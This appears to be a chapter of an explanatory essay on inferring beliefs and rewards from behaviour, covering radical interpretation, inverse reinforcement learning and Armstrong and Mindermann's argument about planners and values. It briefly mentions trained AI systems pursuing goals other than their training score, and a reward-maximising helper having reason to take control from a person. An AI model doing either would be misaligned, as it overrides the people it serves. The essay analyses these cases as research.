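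A reader of the post objected that most people think the café is open or closed regardless of where they go, so an observer who takes this for granted can reject the "after" columns. Abram answered that axioms such as Savage's can forbid the transformation, but called that cheating. The assumption is reasonable for Ana, but it is an assumption about her beliefs that the observer added rather than inferred from her behaviour. Another reader gave an example from finance. Suppose investors pay a lot for insurance against a crash. They may think a crash unlikely but expect to need the money badly if one comes, or they may value money equally in good times and bad and think a crash quite likely. Traders use the probabilities from the second interpretation every day to price financial contracts, whatever investors really expect.

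The freedom disappears if the agent's utilities have no limit in either direction. For any *c* other than zero, some proposition would make *cU* + *d* negative. So *c* must be 0 and *d* must be 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and allows only the harmless rescaling *aU* + *b*. An observer can hardly assume that an agent's utilities are unlimited. Broome notes that an agent with unlimited utilities has no best or worst proposition, but that the same is true of some agents with limited utilities. Jeffrey found an exact test for unlimited utilities, but Broome considers it too opaque to convey what such preferences would be like.

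### Charity towards the agent

If an observer cannot separate belief from desire using preferences alone, they need another basis for choosing between accounts. Philosophers study this problem as *radical interpretation*, the task of working out what someone believes, wants and means without assuming any of it. Donald Davidson introduced the term in 1973 when writing about language. To know what a stranger's sentence means, an interpreter has to know what the stranger believes, but most of the evidence about those beliefs comes from the stranger's sentences. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson compared this problem to decision theory, where choices depend on both beliefs and desires.

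According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Davidson's solution was to hold one factor steady while studying the other. To do this, the interpreter follows the *principle of charity* and assumes that the stranger is largely rational and has mostly true beliefs.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, extended the task to desires. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his past and what he would have done in other circumstances, and has to work out Karl's attitudes from these facts. Two of Lewis's principles matter most for Ana's case. The first is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour rational. The second is that they should be the ones we would have had in his place, given his life's evidence, a shared way of learning from evidence and shared basic values.

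Lewis's version of charity can help an interpreter decide whether Ana's beliefs or her desires explain her behaviour. If she ate at the café yesterday and has heard nothing since, nothing in her life explains a belief that it is closed, so the interpreter should explain her behaviour by her desires. If a prankster has taped a "closed" sign to the door and she has seen it, the interpreter should attribute the false belief, because we would have believed the sign too. A principle that always favoured true beliefs would get the second case wrong, though Davidson asked only that most beliefs be true.

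In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn denies that attributing beliefs requires charity. He argues that if it did, the sceptical worry that our beliefs about the external world might be mistaken could not arise, and he considers that consequence absurd. He would first establish what a person perceives and then attribute beliefs on that basis. For Ana, this means asking whether she could see the sign from the pavement.

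Perception gives no similar evidence about desires, so Lewis's interpreter has to rely on shared basic values. This invites the objection that charity imposes the interpreter's own values on the agent. An interpreter who can't imagine a sensible adult choosing sugar over a healthy lunch will conclude that Ana thought the café was closed, while one who likes doughnuts will conclude that she likes them too. Both are being charitable, but each attributes their own values to Ana. The risk is greater when the agent is less like the interpreter, because an interpreter has little reason to expect an octopus or an AI system to share basic human values.

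Lewis later wrote, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983), that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. Looking at other people helps with Ana, since the interpreter can ask what usually leads people into doughnut shops, but it helps less with the first agent of a new kind.

Davidson's defenders can answer this objection by saying that charity is part of what interpretation is, so Ana has no hidden desires that a charitable reading might miss. But this answer allows that several readings may be equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes this indeterminacy thesis, which began with W. V. Quine, as the claim that there can never be one uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe. A helper ordering Ana's lunch still has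 to act on one reading, and if several are equally good, can choose between them only by using their own values.

### Working back from a known goal

The problem becomes much easier if the observer knows either the agent's beliefs or its desires. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about recovering an agent's beliefs when its utility is known. In his example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and its score depends only on curing the patient. A hidden binary variable determines which treatment works. The observer sets this variable to 1 with probability *α*, tells the agent the value of *α*, and watches which treatment it picks as *α* changes.

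Suppose treatment A can work only when the variable is 1, which has probability *α*, and treatment B only when it is 0. Let *r* and *s* be the cure rates the agent expects from A and B in the cases where each can work. The agent should switch from B to A when *αr* = (1 − *α*)*s*. If it switches at *α* = 0.4, then 0.4*r* = 0.6*s*, so *r* is 1.5 times *s*. Other experiments give other equations, and solving them together recovers the agent's causal model of the relevant part of its environment. Each step requires knowing the agent's goal, because the same switching point would imply a different ratio if the agent also cared about A's side effects.

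The theorem covers agents that do nearly as well as possible under every intervention in a large family, including ones that hide information from them. For a perfect agent, the recovered model is exact in almost all cases. For an agent that falls slightly short, the error is roughly proportional to the shortfall. A thermostat does not qualify, because if someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it keeps increasing its output as the room gets colder. An agent that coped with such rewirings would need to track what causes what.

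Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. In a follow-up with David Abel, they considered agents that pursue goals with many steps. If an agent succeeds often enough across a large family of these goals, an observer can extract the environment's transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each new situation) from its policy. For goals that chain *n* sub-goals, the error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, even for agents that usually fail.

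These results describe the model that competent behaviour implies, but they do not show whether anything inside the agent corresponds to it. The method for the treatment case also needs unlimited, exact answers about what the agent would do. In September 2026, Levine listed a version that works from a limited number of observed actions as an open problem.

### Predicting an agent somewhere new

Observers often have only an agent's record in one environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much observers can establish from such a record about what the agent will do under new conditions. The paper makes the observer's task fairly easy by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer can see the utility it receives, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct for the observed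 environment.

Their main example is a medical AI system that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 and aims to make as many patients healthy as possible. Blood pressure, which can be at level 0 or level 1, also affects the disease. In the familiar population, 40% of patients are at level 1. Treatment 1 makes all of these patients healthy, and treatment 0 makes half of them healthy. A hospital wants to use the system for people who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will the system choose for them?

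The record is not enough to answer this, because nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond at level 1. Treatment 1 might make anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients healthy, and treatment 0 anywhere from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match every observation in the familiar environment. Treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20% in the first model, while the rates are 40% and 80% in the second. The system may have learned either model, and its choice of treatment depends on which one it learned.

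In a simple case like this, an observer can rule out a decision only if its best possible result under the new conditions is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. This is easier when the new conditions were common in the familiar environment, because fewer cases are unknown. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the range of possible results. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, no matter how long they have watched the agent.

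Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred even in situations where its behaviour is known. By one common standard, a decision is fair to a person if the result would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour can never rule out that it believes its decisions are fair in this sense, nor show that it believes they are even close to fair. Behaviour does, however, place some limits on how much harm the agent expects from a decision compared with a default.

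These limits do not conflict with the theorem about causal models, because that theorem assumes the observer can test the agent under a family of interventions. Here the observer has only a record from one environment and has to guess about the next. An observer would learn much more about Ana's beliefs about the café by changing the sign on its door a few times than by watching another hundred ordinary lunches.

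All of this assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider a medical AI system that has come to pursue its own notion of health, which the observer cannot see. If patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the system's measure at least 90% of the time, the record still gives some information, but it leaves a wider range of possible choices. If there is no known link between the two measures, the record gives no information. AI developers may well be in this position, since they know the score they used in training but a trained system often ends up pursuing something else. Levine notes that an observer cannot, even in principle, recover both the goal and the world model from behaviour without further assumptions. Most research on inferring reward functions therefore assumes that the agent's beliefs about its surroundings are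 known and infers only the goal.

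## Recovering the reward of an agent assumed rational

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the standard way to infer an agent's goal when the observer knows how the agent's surroundings work and assumes that the agent knows too. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function and a machine learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer which reward function it could have been maximising. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes two uses for this method. A machine could learn a skill by watching an expert, and a scientist could find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising.

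At each step, the agent is in a *state* and chooses an *action*. Action *a* in state *s* brings a reward *r*(*s*,*a*) and leads to a next state *s*′ with some probability. These probabilities are the *dynamics* of the environment. The agent maximises its expected return, which is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by *γ*ᵗ. The *discount factor* *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient agent. Each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so unlike Ana on the temptation account, this agent never switches from one lunch to another merely because it has walked closer to one of them.

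An observer with enough time can count how often the agent takes each action in each state, and how often each action leads to each next state. Theorists therefore usually assume that the observer knows the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor exactly, and that only the reward function is unknown. If two reward functions still fit, more data of the same kind will not distinguish them.

### Rewards that explain anything

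If the agent always takes a best action, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with whatever it does, just as indifference between all bundles is consistent with any set of purchases.

Zero is the extreme member of a large set. Suppose for simplicity that the reward depends only on the state. Write *R* for the list of rewards and *P* for the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy. The expected returns from the various states are then *V* = (*I* − *γP*)⁻¹*R*, where *I* is the identity matrix. The reward for the present state is the same whatever the agent does next, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, the policy is optimal if and only if

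*PV* ≥ *P*ₐ*V*

in every state and for every alternative action *a*, where *P*ₐ holds the transition probabilities of that action. Each line of this condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Setting them all to zero satisfies every line, and doubling any solution gives another.

Ng and Russell chose from this set by favouring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. That excludes the zero reward, but it is a convention, since nothing about Ana suggests that her real preferences are the ones that would make her choice of lunch most clear-cut. Real behaviour also varies from day to day, whereas an agent that always took the single best action in each state would act the same way whenever it was in that state. Most later methods therefore assume an agent that favours better actions but does not always take the best one.

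### Why the policy leaves the reward open

In the most common model of such an agent, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected return. Let *Q*(*s*,*a*) be the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s*, in units that set the amount of randomness to 1. Then

*π*(*a*|*s*) = exp *Q*(*s*,*a*) / Σ exp *Q*(*s*,*b*),

where the sum runs over all the actions *b* available in *s*. The sum depends only on the state, so call its logarithm *V*(*s*). This is the agent's expected return from *s* onwards, with an allowance for the randomness of its choices. Taking logarithms gives log *π*(*a*|*s*) = *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*). But *Q*(*s*,*a*) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted expected return from the next state, *r*(*s*,*a*) + *γE*[*V*(*s*′)]. Putting the two together,

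*r*(*s*,*a*) = log *π*(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*) − *γE*[*V*(*s*′)].

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except *V*, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any function *V* gives a reward that produces the observed policy. If we choose any number *V*(*s*) for each state and let the formula define *r*, then *r*(*s*,*a*) + *γE*[*V*(*s*′)] equals log *π*(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*). Summing the exponentials of this over the actions gives exp *V*(*s*), because the probabilities sum to 1, and this is what the definition of *V* requires. Only one function meets that requirement when *γ* is below 1, so the chosen numbers are the agent's true expected returns under this reward, and its policy is the observed one.

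With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* unknown rewards. The policy provides *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves *n* numbers undetermined, one for each state.

Setting *V* to zero everywhere gives the reward log *π*(*a*|*s*), which fits any policy that gives every action some chance. On this account, Ana does some things more often than others simply because she likes doing them more, and she has no reason to think ahead. This reward is a trivial solution for the noisy agent, as the zero reward was for the perfect one.

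Engineers call the change from one *V* to another *reward shaping*. They may use it to give a learning machine hints, for instance by rewarding it for getting closer to its destination. If Φ is any function of the state, they can add *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each move from *s* to *s*′. Over a long path, each later state's Φ is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The agent cannot change where it started, so the hints do not alter which path is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment.

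### The café or the left turn

Suppose Ana leaves her office every day and turns left to eat at the café or right to eat at the doughnut shop. The state is where she eats today, and the action is the direction she takes tomorrow. Her discount factor is 0.5, and she turns left on 73% of days, wherever she ate the day before.

On the turn account, each left turn is worth 1 to Ana and each right turn 0, perhaps because the left side of the street is sunny, and she does not care what she eats. On the café account, each café lunch is worth 2 and each doughnut lunch 0, and she does not care which way she walks. Turning left therefore brings a reward of 2 one step later, which she discounts to 1. On both accounts, turning left is worth 1 more to her than turning right, so she turns left with probability *e*/(1 + *e*), or about 73%.

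Now the two businesses swap premises, and Ana knows it. The table gives the share of days on which she turns left.

| | Left leads to the café | Left leads to the doughnuts |
|---|---|---|
| Turn account | 73% | 73% |
| Café account | 73% | 27% |

A helper who had settled on the turn account would now steer Ana towards doughnuts that she does not want.

The result is consistent with the guarantee that shaping is safe in every environment. Shaping the café account with Φ = 2 for the café and 0 for the doughnut shop gives a reward of 1 for heading to the café and 0 for heading to the doughnut shop. This reward is for heading to the café wherever it is, so it stays equivalent to the original account after the swap. The observer goes wrong by recording it as a reward for turning left, which was equivalent only while the café was on the left.

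Many mixtures of the two accounts fit as well. If *l* is the worth of a left turn and *d* the worth of eating at the café instead of the doughnut shop, her 73% establishes only that

*l* + 0.5*d* = 1.

As with the doughnut and the closed café, the observer has one relation and two unknowns.

### What narrows the set

Watching Ana after the swap gives a second equation. Left now leads away from the café, so we can infer *l* − 0.5*d* from her behaviour. If she turns left on 27% of days, *l* − 0.5*d* = −1, and the two equations give *l* = 0 and *d* = 2. A change in her patience would also distinguish the two accounts. In the original layout with a discount factor of 0.25, the turn account still predicts that she turns left on 73% of days, while the café account predicts 62%.

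Cao and colleagues proved more generally that two policies for the same reward, under different dynamics or discount factors, determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the exact condition in terms of shaping. The reward cannot be identified if one shaping of it in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same result, leaving aside shapings that only add a constant. The constant does not affect the agent's choices, so behaviour cannot reveal it.

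They also tested this on a made-up problem with ten states, five actions and a random reward function. Given the exact policy at a discount factor of 0.95, their procedure started from six random points and each time found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were not the true rewards. When they added the policy at a discount factor of 0.25, the procedure recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with some numerical error.

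Outside a simulation, a second policy is harder to obtain, because people's patience rarely changes while all their other preferences stay the same. An observer could compare Ana with a less patient colleague, but would have to assume that both like the same things. Changing the environment is more practical for an observer who can run experiments, though a small change may not help much. When two environments are nearly alike, they give nearly the same equations, so small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

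An observer who cannot get a second policy can instead restrict the form of the reward. If Ana cares only about where she eats, then *l* = 0 and *d* = 2. This assumption implies that she turns left equally often whether she ate at the café or the doughnut shop the day before. A difference would refute the assumption, but equal frequencies would not confirm it, because the turn account also implies them.

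The observer may be unable to determine even a reward that depends only on the state if the agent cannot influence some of what happens. Suppose Ana works in town and at home on alternate days, whatever she does. She may care which kind of day it is, as she may care about the weather on her walk to lunch, but she can choose neither. The observer can add *c* to the reward of every town day and subtract *c*/*γ* from the reward of every home day. The two changes cancel over each pair of days, so the observer cannot tell from her behaviour which kind of day she likes better.

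A deadline can also provide the extra constraint needed to identify the reward. If rewards stay the same over time and the observer knows the agent's final reward, changes in behaviour as the deadline approaches help to separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions for this. Roughly, the agent must be able to reach every state, and its possible routes must differ enough in how much time it spends in each state.

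Economists often rely on an *anchor action*, an action whose reward they already know. If they know its reward in every state, the formula for *r* gives one equation per state for the unknown *V*, and solving these equations gives all the other rewards. One study of serialised fiction used leaving as the anchor, assuming that a reader who stops gets nothing more from the story.

A wrong anchor causes errors that the agent's past behaviour does not reveal. Suppose an economist assumes that a right turn is worth 0 to Ana wherever she is eating. Then *d* must be 0 and *l* must be 1, so the assumption alone selects the turn account. That account fits her past behaviour perfectly even if the café account is true, and the economist discovers the mistake only when the businesses swap premises.

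### When the leftover ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compared how much ambiguity about the reward function remains after observing different kinds of data with how much is acceptable for different uses. An engineer who wants a machine to act optimally in the environment where the data came from can ignore the ambiguity left by the policies discussed here, because every reward function that fits the policy leads to actions that are also optimal under the true one.

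The ambiguity becomes serious when the environment changes. In their framework the reward may depend on where an action leads, and the policy then reveals only the average over the possible results. Suppose a left turn takes Ana to an open café nine times out of ten and to a locked door otherwise. Rewards of 10 for the open café and 0 for the locked door average 9, as do rewards of 9 and 9, or 0 and 90. The last pair would mean she prefers the locked door, but her choices can't distinguish the three pairs while the odds stay the same. If the café starts opening only half the time, the averages become 5, 9 and 45. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the old behaviour can assign any average to an action.

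This result is a worst case, and it depends on allowing the reward to be any function of the outcome. An observer who is sure that Ana does not want a locked door can rule out the third account, but that assurance has to come from something other than her left turns.

Other kinds of data narrow down the reward further. Suppose a person repeatedly picks the better of two short stretches of behaviour, with errors that become exponentially rarer as the gap in return grows. With unlimited data, these comparisons fix the reward of every possible step, because a stretch can consist of a single step. A person who never made errors would reveal less, because the frequency of errors shows how strong a preference is, while perfect answers show only which option the person prefers. This advantage disappears if people's errors do not follow the assumed pattern, and Skalse and colleagues point out that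 demonstrations by people rarely fit such models perfectly.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an experiment by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine that shows the practical difference. A simulated four-legged ant trained to imitate an expert's movements failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. With a reward learned by another method, which tried to separate the immediate reward from the expected return, the ant developed a new way of crawling. That method's guarantee holds only when the environment is deterministic and the reward depends on the state alone.

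### The same problem in economics

Economists have also worked on this problem, using what they call *dynamic discrete choice* models. In 1987 John Rust studied how the head of maintenance at a bus company decided when to replace engines. An engine with high mileage costs more to run, but a new one is expensive, so each decision depends on what the manager expects to happen later. Rust inferred the costs that would make the observed decisions sensible.

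Rawat and Rust show that the usual models in inverse reinforcement learning and economics lead to the same formulas but interpret the randomness in an agent's choices differently. In much of inverse reinforcement learning, the agent gains something from varying its actions. In the economists' models, the agent always takes the option that appeals to it most at that moment, but part of each option's appeal is temporary and hidden from the observer. An early Bayesian method treats the variation as error. Ana's right turns on 27% of days could therefore reflect a liking for variety, a passing taste for doughnuts or mistakes. The formulas do not distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to discourage her from turning right.

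Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, were among those who showed that choices alone do not determine the rewards behind them. The ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference between the expected returns of two actions in the same state, but not how much of that difference comes from immediate reward. This matters to economists because they often want to predict behaviour under policies that nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Kenneth Gillingham, Rust and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and simulated alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. This forecast depends on the assumptions they used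 to recover those preferences.

An observer can make some forecasts without resolving the ambiguity. Suppose every left turn now earns Ana a voucher that the observer knows is worth 0.5 to her. Under the turn account, the café account and every mixture of the two, the advantage of turning left rises from 1 to 1.5, so they all predict the same behaviour. The same holds for any known addition to the rewards, as long as the actions still lead to the same places. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues that identifies broader classes of such forecasts.

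### Putting beliefs back in

All these methods need the agent's own probabilities. Economists usually obtain them by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the actual frequencies of events. The observer can then estimate the beliefs by watching the world. Some newer methods of inverse reinforcement learning work directly from recorded moves between states without estimating these probabilities, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods tacitly make the same assumption.

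The assumption can lead an observer to mistake an agent's false belief for a preference. Suppose the café account is true, but Ana has not heard that the businesses have swapped premises. She keeps turning left with a probability of 73%. An observer who assumes that she knows about the swap gets the equations *l* + 0.5*d* = 1 and *l* − 0.5*d* = 1, whose only solution is *l* = 1 and *d* = 0. The second environment should have identified her preferences, but it leads the observer to conclude wrongly that Ana likes turning left and does not care about lunch.

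Trying to infer everything at once makes the problem worse. Even this small example has nine unknown numbers (four rewards, four probabilities that Ana assigns to the results of her actions, and her discount factor), and her policy provides only two numbers from which to infer them.

When the reward is beyond reasonable doubt, researchers can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, Rust and Kin-Ping Wong. At each score, the server chooses a direction for the serve. The researchers assumed that winning the game is worth 1 to the server and losing it 0. With some restrictions on the form that beliefs could take, they inferred how servers think each direction affects their chances of winning. They concluded that servers make suboptimal choices because their beliefs are distorted. This assumes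 that servers choose well given what they believe. The same serves could also come from servers who have accurate beliefs but fail to act on them. Rawat and Rust note that economists and computer scientists have done little work on distinguishing these explanations.

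## Inferring the values of an agent that makes mistakes

The tennis researchers could at least take for granted that a server wants to win. Someone who watches Ana walk into the doughnut shop knows neither what she wants nor how she goes wrong, and has to infer both from the same walk. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem in its most general form. A planner *p*, biases included, and a reward function *R* form a *compatible* pair if together they produce Ana's policy *π*. Their argument runs as follows:

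1. However long an observer watches Ana, her behaviour can teach them at most her policy.
2. Her planner could be any function from reward functions to policies.
3. So every reward function is compatible with her policy, given a suitable planner.
4. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
5. A pair that matches our judgements about her values and mistakes is more complicated than these.
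6. So a preference for simple explanations will not lead the observer to her values.

The observer therefore needs a *normative assumption* about what counts as Ana's value or as her mistake, which the observer cannot infer from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that what ought to be does not follow from facts about what is.

### Every reward function fits

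The third step has a one-line proof. Suppose we claim that Ana most wants to stub her toe. Let her planner be a function that returns her actual policy whatever reward function it receives. Given the toe-stubbing reward, it returns her policy, so the planner and reward are compatible with that policy. The same planner works for any other reward function.

More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows Ana's whole policy, and all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour. When the café and the doughnut shop swapped premises, the observer could separate the turn account from the café account only by assuming that Ana chose in the same way before and after. If the planner is unknown, either account can be made to fit whatever she does after the swap.

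This ignorance can lead a helper to choose badly. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between its expected return and the best return available. Suppose a helper orders Ana's lunch, and each lunch is worth something between −1 and 1 to her. A helper who always orders from the café risks a regret of 2, the worst possible, because the café lunch might be worth −1 and the other lunch 1. A helper who tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no helper can guarantee less. In general, for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017 for machines with an unreliable reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to unknown planners.

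### Three absurd accounts of Ana

So far this is unsurprising, because an observer usually can't conclude anything without making assumptions. Scientists normally deal with this problem by preferring simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that preferring simple theories doesn't work here, which they do by constructing three pairs that fit any policy.

At lunch, Ana sets out for the café instead of staying at home. At the shop door, she goes in instead of walking on. The table gives the reward for each of these four actions under each pair.

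| Planner | Set out | Stay in | Go in | Walk on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what Ana does, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Under the indifferent planner, Ana wants nothing and acts mechanically, so a helper who believed this account would have no reason to do anything for her. Under the greedy planner, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment and never makes a mistake, so a helper who believed it would make sure she kept doing what she does now. Under the anti-greedy planner, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst action, so a helper who believed it would try to stop her whatever she did.

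To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length *K* of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for Ana's policy if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So for some small number *a*,

*K*(*π*) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a*.

A program for her policy also becomes a program for any of the three absurd pairs with a short addition. For the greedy pair, the addition returns 1 if an action is the one Ana's policy takes and 0 otherwise. If *b* is the length of the longest such addition, then

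*K*(absurd pair) ≤ *K*(*π*) + *b* ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a* + *b*.

This holds for every compatible pair, including the true one, so none can be more than *a* + *b* simpler than the absurd pairs.

Another pair predicts the same walk as the true pair. It reverses the signs in the temptation account, so that the café lunch is worth −10 to Ana and the doughnut −6, and its planner reverses them back before planning. This pair is almost as simple as the true one, but a helper who acted on it would above all keep Ana away from the café.

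### Could simplicity still work?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the true pair for Ana is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is enormously long. They therefore restrict the result to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing the signs of both. In such a language, a short name for the true pair also makes the absurd pairs short, because it gives a short program for Ana's policy, from which short programs for the absurd pairs can be built.

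Because of this restriction, the argument needs its fifth step, that a reasonable pair is more complicated than the absurd ones, and this step is a conjecture. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a pair's probability. If the true pair were the simplest and the absurd pairs were 30 bits longer, the prior would favour the true pair by about a billion to one. A reviewer who read an early version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS 2018 objected that it did not justify this step or put an upper limit on the constants. Armstrong and Mindermann's reply persuaded the reviewer on the first point.

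One argument for the conjecture is that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of information. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to give the size of every such effect. It would also include choices that the policy does not determine. American and Indian observers have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answers to a famous puzzle about gambles are rational, sometimes changing their minds after hearing an argument. A division of Ana's behaviour into values and mistakes therefore contains information about whoever made it.

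This is good evidence that people disagree, but weaker evidence about program length. The shortest program that generates a person's behaviour might well contain something like goals and a method of pursuing them, since that is a compact way to produce purposeful behaviour. A preference for simplicity could then favour a pair close to the one we want. It would still give almost no reason to reject the same pair with both signs reversed, because adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program.

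Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as Ana's policy itself, though it seems to penalise the greedy pair, because a greedy planner has to run the policy once for every action it compares. Limiting only the reward function's complexity allows the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy one. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but we could then treat Ana as indifferent on some days and greedy on the others, and choose the days to make the planner and reward function about equally complex.

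### Which planners, and whose judgement

A more natural objection is that an indifferent planner does not plan. If Ana came to love soup, we would expect her to act differently, but this planner would act the same. Requiring planners to respond to rewards would exclude it, but not the greedy and anti-greedy planners. Also requiring them to look ahead and broadly seek reward would still leave both the temptation account and the preference account, which call for opposite kinds of help. To exclude either one, the observer has to make a normative assumption about which failures someone like Ana is likely to have.

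Some researchers hope to derive the planner from the limits on human thinking, by treating biases as the best use of scarce time and memory in the environment where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. The approach would also assume that human goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which is clearly false of people who use contraception.

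Yet people judge one another's mistakes every day, and they often agree. If Ana's friends all say that the doughnut was a lapse, they have found something that, by the theorem, nobody can infer from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Could an observer use the same assumptions?

What Ana's friends say is also behaviour, so the same theorem applies to a record of it. The observer has to add the assumption that considered judgements about mistakes are mostly right. This seems to me the best kind of normative assumption available, because it takes one sentence to state and lets the observer use a huge amount of evidence. But it brings in any prejudices the judges share, and it presupposes that Ana has settled preferences beneath her errors. It also helps little with an AI system or an octopus,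 because people have no practice in judging the mistakes of such agents. For these agents, and perhaps for Ana too, the observer may also need evidence from inside the agent.

The choice of a pair also determines what counts as manipulation. Ana's policy includes what she would do after seeing a manipulative advertisement. If she then buys ten doughnuts, her behaviour is compatible with a pair in which she rationally pursues a new desire and with one in which the advertisement overrides what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest calling an action an override if it puts a person in situations where their policy does poorly according to their own reward function. By that test, failing to make Ana perfectly rational also counts as an override, and a machine that maximises her reward function has a reason to take control from her whenever she errs. A good helper would therefore need more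 than a correct reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

### Treating mistakes as noise

The most common normative assumption is *noisy rationality*. This is the exponential choice model from the previous section, which treats every departure from the best action as a random mistake.

If Ana eats doughnuts on two days out of three, noisy rationality implies that she values the doughnut more than the café lunch, by log 2, or about 0.7 in units of the noise. If the temptation account is correct, this conclusion is false, but seeing thirty more lunches in the same proportion would still make the observer more confident of it. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

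*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies exactly which errors the model is robust to. If the observer only needs to know which policies are best for the agent, the true agent can depart from the assumed formula in many ways, as long as it takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the observer needs the full ranking of policies, the model can be wrong only about the amount of noise. The older assumption that an agent always acts optimally is not robust to any errors. Ana's lapses violate even the first, looser condition, because on the temptation account her most frequent action at the shop door is the wrong one.

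### Writing the biases in

An observer who knows what kinds of mistakes people make can build them into the planner. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and temptation. They defined an agent by how much it values each restaurant, its beliefs about which are open, its impatience *k*, how noisy its choices are, and whether it foresees its own lapses. They then used Bayes' rule to infer all of these together from a few of the agent's walks.

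A *naive* agent, like Ana on the temptation account, expects its future self to weigh options as it does now. A *sophisticated* agent knows it will give in at the door. With the earlier numbers, a sophisticated Ana at home still scores the doughnut at 1.5, but she rules out the direct route to the café because she would not get past the shop. If a detour well away from the shop takes five steps, the café scores 10/6, or about 1.67, so she takes the detour. If it takes six steps, the café scores 10/7, or about 1.43, so she goes to the shop for a doughnut. Her values are the same in both cases, so an observer has to model her foresight to explain why she chooses the doughnut when the detour is longer.

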